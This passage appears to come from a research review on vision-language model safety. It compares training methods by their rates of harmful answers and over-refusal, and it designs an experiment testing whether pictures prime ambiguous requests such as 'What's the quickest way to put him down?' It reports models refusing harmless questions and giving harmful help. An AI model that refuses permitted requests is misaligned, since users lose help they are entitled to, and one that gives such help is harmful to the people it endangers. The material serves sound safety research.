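| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Paired examples | 69.5 | 7.0 |
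| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL | 61.1 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Paired examples | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL | 68.9 | 25.0 |

It's unclear whether the pairing explains the low rate of over-refusal, because Lee and colleagues don't report a version trained on unpaired pictures, and Pragma-VL also differs in its data, objective and amount of training. The 7% figure may be too optimistic, since the VLGuard-trained LLaVA refused few of the same dataset's harmless questions but most of SPA-VL's.

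Pairing also doesn't prevent another shortcut. The same model wrote the harmless and the risky requests, and the risky ones may share some phrasing. A VLM could learn to refuse that phrasing whatever the picture shows, which is the problem Chen and colleagues found in VLGuard.

Preventing both shortcuts would also require two pictures for each request. Here is an invented example with a metal saucepan and an ordinary glass mixing bowl.

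| Request | Saucepan | Glass bowl |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I heat it in the microwave?" | Warn | Help |
| "Can I heat it over a gas flame?" | Help | Warn |

A model that uses only the picture or only the request has a 50% chance of predicting the right answer, so it has to use both to do better. Sets with this property would be harder to write for serious harms, because a picture that makes one request dangerous often makes several others dangerous too.

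### Teaching warnings instead of refusals

A flat refusal is often the wrong response to a hazard. Someone about to put a saucepan in the microwave, for example, would be better off with an explanation. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-VL-4B to give this kind of answer.

They used 1,447 pairs of images and requests, each with notes about what the picture and words actually established, what remained unclear, and which harmless purposes were plausible. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, received the notes. The copy in training, the student, received only the image and request and wrote an answer. At each word, the training compared the two copies' predictions for what should come next:

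loss = (1/L) Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

L is the length of the answer, qₜ and pₜ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the word at position t, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. The student learns to answer as if it had the notes. The researchers also mixed in 2,500 ordinary conversations to preserve the student's general abilities.

The main measure was the percentage of answers that a judging model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated both fully safe and reasonably helpful. The table compares the finished method with the original model, a version trained on VLGuard, and two control versions trained with different notes.

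| Test | Original | VLGuard | Notes from other examples | Notes guessing at motives | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO and HoliSafe | 43.9 | 40.8 | 43.6 | 41.7 | 53.5 |
| BeaverTails-V | 31.0 | 8.5 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 49.0 |
| MSSBench | 39.0 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| MOSSBench | 29.3 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 30.3 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 13.3 | 34.1 |

The most useful control used notes from other examples. These notes had the same style and subject matter but didn't match the image and request, and the whole improvement on SIUO and HoliSafe disappeared. The model must have learned something about how to handle particular combinations of image and request, because a general increase in caution wouldn't depend on which notes went with which image.

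On MSSBench, however, where the same request appears with a safe picture in one case and a dangerous one in another, the full method did no better than the original model. The gains elsewhere may therefore come partly from better-written warnings.

MOSSBench contains harmless requests that look sensitive, so it's the best test of over-refusal here. The full method scored almost 8 points higher than the original model, while VLGuard training reduced the score to 8%. The model trained on 30,000 preference pairs from SPA-VL scored 36.3%, which is about two requests out of 300 below the original. These scores also reflect how helpful the other answers were, and Deng and colleagues don't give separate refusal rates.

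VLGuard scores near zero on MM-SafetyBench under a measure where a blunt refusal of a harmful request counts as a failure because it offers no useful alternative. The low score therefore doesn't mean that VLGuard made the model dangerous.

The notes that guessed at motives came from an existing dataset, and some attributed harmful intentions to the user without support from the image or request. Giving the untrained model these notes was enough to raise the share of answers that began with a refusal from 13% to 45%, compared with 12% when it was given the new notes. Pushing a model towards a harmful reading can evidently make it refuse much more often, as one would expect if a picture primed that reading. But these notes stated the motive outright, so the model was relying on bad evidence, and priming isn't needed to explain the refusals.

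### Training on threatening pictures

The training method that sounds most like priming uses no refusals. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned summaries of AI safety papers into 700 threatening pictures, with details such as dark lighting, warning signs and surveillance cameras. They wrote neutral questions about the pictures, such as what the image shows, and had GPT-4o-mini supply factual answers. They trained four VLMs on these 4,200 questions and answers, updating only the language model in each.

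All four models became safer. Averaged over three benchmarks, the rate of harmful answers fell from 39% to 14% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 69% to 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the drop was larger when the harmful request was printed in the image (32% to 6%) than on SPA-VL (45% to 23%), where the harm often depended on how the image related to the question.

The trained models refused between 1.8% and 3.5% of ordinary questions from MM-Vet, compared with 9% to 13% after VLGuard training. This is encouraging, but few of those questions concern anything sensitive, and the researchers don't report how often the models refused them before refusal training.

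They propose that the threatening pictures gave the models a more cautious character. They found a feature in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they associated with words like "warning" and "caution" and that became more active after training. Strengthening it in the original model reduced harmful answers by 18 points, and removing it from the trained model increased them by 14, so the training does seem to have made the model more cautious.

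It is much less certain that the threatening content made the model safer, because Yang and colleagues didn't train a version on harmless pictures. Training on thousands of sober descriptions by GPT-4o-mini might make a model safer even if they described everyday objects. For example, the model might learn to describe an image instead of following instructions printed in it.

Two of their other results leave the same doubt. Training on 50 pictures in any one of 12 visual styles reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's harmful answers to printed requests from 36% to between 11% and 14%. The researchers infer that the threatening content mattered more than the style, but the rates would also be similar if the pictures had little effect. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with stronger models, harmful answers fell only to between 22% and 29%. They attribute this to less threatening pictures, but the stronger models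 also wrote different answers.

They report that training on text-only safety data worked less well than training on pictures, and argue that safety doesn't transfer from text to images. This seems to contradict the earlier study by Chakraborty and colleagues. But their text data wasn't a matched version of the picture data, so the comparison can't show that the pictures made the difference. The text training also didn't involve unlearning, which could explain why safety carried over better in the earlier study.

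If the threatening pictures did cause the change, the effect would resemble priming in one way, because exposure to related content would have altered later behaviour without any instruction to be careful. But a picture acts as a prime only while it is in the input. This training changed the models' weights, and the caution persisted with entirely different pictures, so it is a form of learning. The experiment also didn't test whether the models interpreted any ambiguous word differently after training. They may have interpreted every request as before and applied a lower threshold for refusing.

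## Which experiments would separate priming from other causes?

An experiment on image priming has to keep the words of a request fixed, change only what the picture shows, and record both how the model interpreted the request and how it answered. It also needs pictures that give the model no good reason to change its interpretation. No published experiment appears to do all of this, but researchers have used most of the parts separately. The design below combines them, using "What's the quickest way to put him down?" as the example request. Its numbers are invented unless they come from a named study.

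### Writing the requests

Each request should have a harmful meaning and a harmless one, and researchers should ask people how they read it before testing any model. If 20 of 100 people take a request to be about killing when they read it without a picture, that 20% is the human baseline. Researchers can then drop requests that nearly everyone reads the same way, since a picture can do little to change that reading.

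Each question also needs one version from a harmless user and one from a harmful user. A short sentence before the question can hint at the user's purpose without settling it. "He's been crying for an hour" suggests a tired parent, while "He gets home alone at nine" suggests a threat. Without the harmless version, researchers couldn't tell a model that recognises danger from one that refuses everything.

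The experiment also needs requests with only one meaning, such as "How do I warm his milk?" and "What's the quickest way to kill him?" If a picture changes the answers to these requests, it must be doing something other than priming a second meaning.

### Making the picture irrelevant

When a user sends their own photo of a handgun, the photo is evidence of what they mean. Researchers can remove most of this evidence by telling the model that the app attaches a random stock photo to every message. If the model interprets this information correctly, the photo should not change how it reads the message, so any effect of the photo's content is larger than the evidence justifies.

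In a parallel version, the user says they have just taken the photo, so the picture should matter. To estimate how much, a second group of people can rate the question with each picture. Their ratings aren't a perfect standard, because pictures might prime people too.

Researchers can compare how a model responds to the user's own photo and to a random one. If it responds only to the user's own photo, it is using the photo as evidence. If it responds to neither, it is failing to combine image and text. If it responds even to the random photo, it may be primed, although researchers should check in a separate conversation that it correctly identifies the photo as random.

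The sentence about the photo could change the answers, as mentioning an MRI scan did in the study of depression. Researchers should therefore use the same sentence with every picture and run the no-picture condition both with and without that sentence.

### Choosing the pictures

The main comparison crosses two properties that earlier experiments usually varied together.

| | Harmful content | Harmless content |
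|---|---|---|
| Related to the request | Handgun | Cot |
| Unrelated to the request | Burning car | Kettle |

Suppose the model gives harmful help 2% of the time when shown the kettle and 6% when shown the handgun. If the rate with the burning car is also 6%, alarming content is the likely cause. If it is 2%, the handgun's relation to the request probably matters. Priming also predicts that the model will more often interpret the request as being about bedtime when shown the cot, and about killing when shown the handgun.

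The pictures should otherwise be as similar as possible, which researchers can achieve by editing different objects into the same scene. Wu, Zhao and colleagues built 10,115 pairs of this general kind for *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), in which the words stay the same and changing the picture makes a safe request unsafe. They edited some pictures from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe, so that traces of editing wouldn't always appear in pictures with the same label.

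Editing a picture can change more than the intended region. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, made 60 pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in one marked region, but 46 of the pairs also differed elsewhere. Researchers should use many pictures of each kind, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual photograph of a gun.

Three further conditions test whether the model is reacting to the presence of an image: no image, a blank image and random noise. The blank image and the noise may not be neutral. In VISAFE-EVAL, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B refused 3.1% of harmless questions with a blank image and 10.4% with noise. The choice of baseline can also reverse a result. With harmful pictures, Qwen3-VL-2B refused harmful requests more often than with no image, but less often than with an unrelated photograph.

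Researchers can also make a noise control from the photograph itself. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes making a neutral copy of an image by adding random noise to every pixel. The copy works as a control only if the noise hides the object, which researchers can check by prompting the model to describe it.

Replacing each picture with a written caption tests whether the effect depends on vision. If "a handgun on a shelf" changes how the model interprets the question as much as the photograph does, the concept has the effect whether it arrives as text or as an image. If only the caption has an effect, the model probably recognised the gun poorly or failed to connect it with the question. Captions are less useful for comparing refusal rates, because the word "handgun" may trigger refusals the model learned from text.

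A picture that is related to a question but doesn't apply to it tests whether a loose association is enough to change the answers. A down pillow, for example, is related to the word "down", but the question can't sensibly be about feathers. If the pillow changes the answers as much as the cot does, the cause is probably distraction. Pairing the handgun with the question about warming milk also tests applicability, this time with a dangerous object and a harmless question.

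The last condition shows the picture several turns before the test question. The user might ask for help cataloguing the handgun for a museum, then ask two questions about laundry, then ask how to put him down. The cataloguing is finished by then, so the gun has little bearing on the last question. An effect that survived would therefore be better evidence of priming. If the effect disappeared, the model might have stopped treating the picture as relevant, or the distance might have weakened the priming. Researchers should write the model's earlier replies themselves, because a reply that named the handgun would add a verbal prime.

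### Finding out how the model read the request

The simplest way to learn how a model interprets a request is to ask it, but asking before it responds may change its response. A model that has just written "the user wants to kill someone" may refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. Reasoning first similarly changed how Qwen and Pixtral behaved in Ong's prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers should therefore measure how the model interprets the request in separate conversations. They give it the same picture and request, but ask it to choose what the request means instead of answering it. The options, in random order, are "get him to sleep", "have an animal put to sleep", "kill a person" and "unclear". The choices give an estimate of how often each picture leads to each interpretation.

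Separate conversations can't show how the model read the ambiguous question when it gave harmful help, but the requests with only one meaning can help make up for this. If the model helps with "What's the quickest way to kill him?" 10% of the time when the handgun is present, that rate estimates how often it would help after reading the ambiguous question as being about killing.

The estimate may be too low, because "kill" is more likely to trigger a refusal than "put him down". Researchers can check this by comparing the predicted rate of harmful help with the observed rate. If the model reads the ambiguous question as being about killing 60% of the time, and helps with 10% of plainly worded requests, that reading should produce harmful help in 6% of answers. If the observed rate is 18% and the other readings contribute nothing, the model must be treating the ambiguous wording more leniently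 than the plain wording.

### Splitting a rise in harmful help

The arithmetic behind that check is a general rule. For any picture,

P(harmful help | image) = Σᵣ P(r | image) × P(harmful help | r, image)

where r stands for each possible reading in turn. A picture can raise harmful help by changing how often the model adopts a reading, by changing how often it helps once it has adopted one, or both. Only a change in how often it adopts a reading could be priming.

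The table shows why the total alone isn't enough to separate these causes. It covers only the case where answers about bedtime never help a murderer, and it leaves out the veterinary reading.

| What the handgun changes | Killing reading | Harmful help under that reading | Harmful help overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same as the kettle) | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| The reading | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Compliance | 20% | 30% | 6% |
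| Both | 60% | 30% | 18% |

If the gun image changes only how the model reads the request, or only how willing the model is to comply, harmful help triples, from 2% to 6%. If the image changes both, harmful help rises by 16 points, which is 8 more than the two separate rises combined. Those 8 points arise because the model adopts the killing reading more often and is also more willing to help when it does.

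How much of the 16 points belongs to the reading depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the reading first gives it 4 points and leaves 12 for compliance, while changing compliance first does the reverse. A fair compromise is to multiply each change by the average of the other quantity:

reading: (0.60 − 0.20) × (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.08

compliance: (0.30 − 0.10) × (0.20 + 0.60)/2 = 0.08

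Each accounts for 8 points. Splitting the joint effect equally is a convention, so researchers should also report the original four percentages.

The same rule applies to pictures that prime a harmless reading, such as the old dog in the gunman's photograph. In that example, all of the extra harmful help comes from answers to the veterinary reading, so an experiment that counted only answers to the killing reading would miss it.

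### Has the model become worse at recognising danger?

A fall in refusals of harmful requests may mean that the model has become worse at recognising danger or that it has become less willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it, gives each possibility its own number. Let H be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and F the share of safe requests it refuses. Then

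d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the evidence from the two kinds of case, in units of its spread. Here it measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The threshold, c, is 0 when the model leans neither way and positive when it is reluctant to refuse.

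Suppose replacing the kettle with the cot has the following effect.

| Picture | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Cot | 70% | 3% | 2.41 | 0.68 |

The cot made the model less likely to refuse both safe and unsafe requests, but barely changed its sensitivity to danger. Results from the unsafe requests alone would make the model look much worse at spotting danger.

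This result doesn't rule out priming, even though c is called a threshold. If the cot made the model more likely to interpret both the parent's and the murderer's requests as being about bedtime, refusals would fall in both groups, and c would rise just as it would if the model had become more lenient. Requests with only one meaning can help separate these explanations, because greater leniency should raise c for them too, whereas priming should leave it unchanged.

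Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this method to refusals of text requests in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction in every model. More specific instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but left d′ almost unchanged (2.36 and 2.41).

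The same calculation quantifies the two patterns that Palaskar and colleagues found when they told models to be helpful instead of harmless. For Gemini 1.5, c rose from −0.47 to 0.79 while d′ stayed at about 1.7 to 1.8. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, c stayed at about 0.28 and d′ fell from 1.69 to 0.94.

The sensitivity calculation depends on accurate figures for safe requests, and *SAVeS* gives two conflicting false refusal rates for red circles. Qwen3-VL-8B's sensitivity is 0.83 for white circles. For red circles, it is about the same (0.90) using the higher rate but about twice as high (1.64) using the lower one.

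A refusal rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual fix, which Gupta and Tanwisuth also use, is to add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. A model that refuses none of 100 safe requests then has a refusal rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

### How many requests the experiment needs

Harmful help is rare in many models, so measuring a change in it takes a large experiment. For two separate sets of requests, the approximate number needed in each condition is

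n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harmful help. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 2% and 6%, n is about 370.

Testing each request with both pictures can reduce this number, because the two answers to the same request can be compared directly. About 190 requests would be enough if the handgun picture sometimes turned a safe answer into a harmful one but never did the reverse. Pairing would not reduce the number if the answers with the two pictures were unrelated.

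Showing that the handgun matters only for applicable requests is harder. If harmful help rises from 2% to 6% for ambiguous requests and stays at 2% for the others, researchers need about 570 requests in each of the four conditions to detect the difference between the two effects. A change in how the model reads a request is much easier to detect. By the same formula, a rise from 20% to 60% requires about 20 requests per condition, so a small pilot could show whether the picture affects the reading at all.

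These figures assume independent requests. Running 37 requests ten times each produces 370 answers, but if answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as 67 independent ones. Paraphrases cause the same problem. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a dataset of 900 requests per model for three of its models. Those requests were made from 300 originals with two paraphrases each, so the dataset's effective size is between 300 and 900.

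Pictures vary too, so Ong sensibly compared averages for each picture instead of treating every round as independent evidence. When an experiment varies both the requests and the pictures, the statistical model has to account for variation in both.

Writing hundreds of ambiguous requests takes much more work than running thousands of conversations. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues had 117 pairs in their whole dataset after two people checked that every picture and prompt was harmless alone. A realistic first experiment might therefore be able to detect only larger effects.

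### Judging answers without knowing the condition

A judge who sees a handgun in the picture may read an innocent answer as sinister, so the judge, whether a person or a model, should be blind to which picture the tested model received. But the judge also needs a standard for harmful help, and that standard normally depends on the picture.

Researchers can write down a harmful purpose for each request in advance. The judge receives the request, the purpose and the answer, and decides whether the answer would help someone with that purpose. The purpose is the same in every condition, so it doesn't reveal the picture. Some answers may still reveal it by mentioning a gun or a cot, and researchers should remove those phrases where this doesn't change the advice.

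Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judging model only the answers so that the prompts couldn't influence it. But it's often impossible to tell from an answer alone whether the advice was right. One person labelled 105 of the answers and agreed with the automated labels on 72. In a second experiment, several people could label a larger sample to reduce this uncertainty.

Judges also need more choices than "refused" and "complied", because the best reply to an ambiguous request is often a question, such as "Do you mean a baby or a pet?" Gupta and Tanwisuth recorded clarification separately and found that prompts encouraging clarification raised its share of answers from 32% to 47%. If judges counted clarifying questions as refusals, researchers could mistake a sensible response to ambiguity for over-refusal.

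### Swapping activations between pictures

With an open model, researchers can test whether the picture affects the answer by changing how the model represents the words. They run the same question with the handgun picture and with the kettle picture, and record the model's internal states. Then they repeat the kettle run, replacing the states at "put him down" with those from the handgun run. The two pictures must have the same dimensions so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

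The effect of a swap is usually expressed as recovery:

recovery = (P(swapped) − P(kettle)) / (P(handgun) − P(kettle))

Suppose the chance of the killing reading is 20% with the kettle, 60% with the handgun and 50% after the swap. Recovery is then (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.75, so the states at those three words were enough to reproduce most of the handgun's effect on the reading.

If priming is the cause, this swap should change both the reading and the answer. If the answer changes but the reading doesn't, the words may only carry general caution. As controls, researchers should also swap states at "quickest way" and swap states between two different pictures of kettles, to measure how much any swap disturbs the model.

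Earlier experiments show that results depend heavily on which position and layer are swapped. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues asked three VLMs to classify questions such as "Can I swim here now?" as safe or unsafe, pairing each question with two different pictures. Swapping the patches around the edited object in early layers changed the verdict, while swapping the last position changed it only in later layers, from about layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Swapping the most important word of the question had little effect on average.

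That last result doesn't test priming directly, though it seems to count against it. A picture of dangerous water changes whether swimming is safe without changing what "swim" means. The models also gave a verdict instead of answering the question, and the image experiments used only pairs that the model had already judged correctly, at most 25 of the 60 for any model.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied images that contradict a model's learned associations, such as a picture of a blue banana. They copied the model's internal states from a run with a normally coloured object into a run with the altered one. Replacing the states at every position in one layer switched 60% to 84% of answers to the usual colour, and replacing only those at the image positions had nearly the same effect in most models. Replacing only the state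 at the last position switched at most 1% of answers.

Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that the text positions carried more of a picture's effect on the safety of advice. The differences may come from the tasks or from the layers each group chose. A test of priming should therefore try every layer and swap the image positions, the ambiguous words and the last position separately.

Swapping one real picture for another is more informative than replacing it with noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. This can show which components carry visual information, but swapping a picture of a handgun for one of a kettle shows which components carry the difference between the two.

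### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the result each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. "One-meaning requests" are requests like the question about warming milk.

| Explanation | Reading of the ambiguous request | Pictures that change the answer | One-meaning requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Moves towards the pictured meaning, even when the photo is random | Handgun and cot, much more than burning car, kettle or pillow | Little change |
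| Use of evidence | Moves only when the photo is the user's own | Handgun and cot, when the photo is the user's own | Little change |
| Presence of any image | No change | All of them, including blank and noise | Answers change too |
| Harmful words missing from the text | No change | None, because the words stay fixed | Refusals fall only if a picture replaces a harmful word |
| Different refusal threshold | No change | Handgun and burning car, if alarming content moves the threshold | Answers change too |
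| Failure to combine image and text | No change, even when the photo is the user's own | None, although a caption may work | No change |

Real models will probably show a mixture of causes. For example, an image of a handgun might change how the model interprets an ambiguous request and also make it more cautious. Its answers to requests with only one meaning would then show how much of the effect was caution.

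Existing benchmarks each lack several of the controls needed to fill in this table. VISAFE-EVAL has blank, noise and unrelated pictures, but it lacks captions, related harmless pictures, pictures from earlier in the conversation and deliberately ambiguous requests. VLSU never uses a picture twice, so researchers can't use it to test how one picture affects different requests. It also wasn't built to repeat the same words with different pictures.

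*SAVeS* and ContraSafe-VL keep the words fixed, but their pictures are meant to change the correct answer, so a model that responds to them may be using them as evidence rather than being primed. *SAVeS* also tells the model to check for risks before planning, which could change the decision it is measuring. ContraSafe-VL takes its safety labels from a vote of three models. Ong's experiment used irrelevant pictures, as a test of priming requires, but it had no ambiguous words or neutral pictures.
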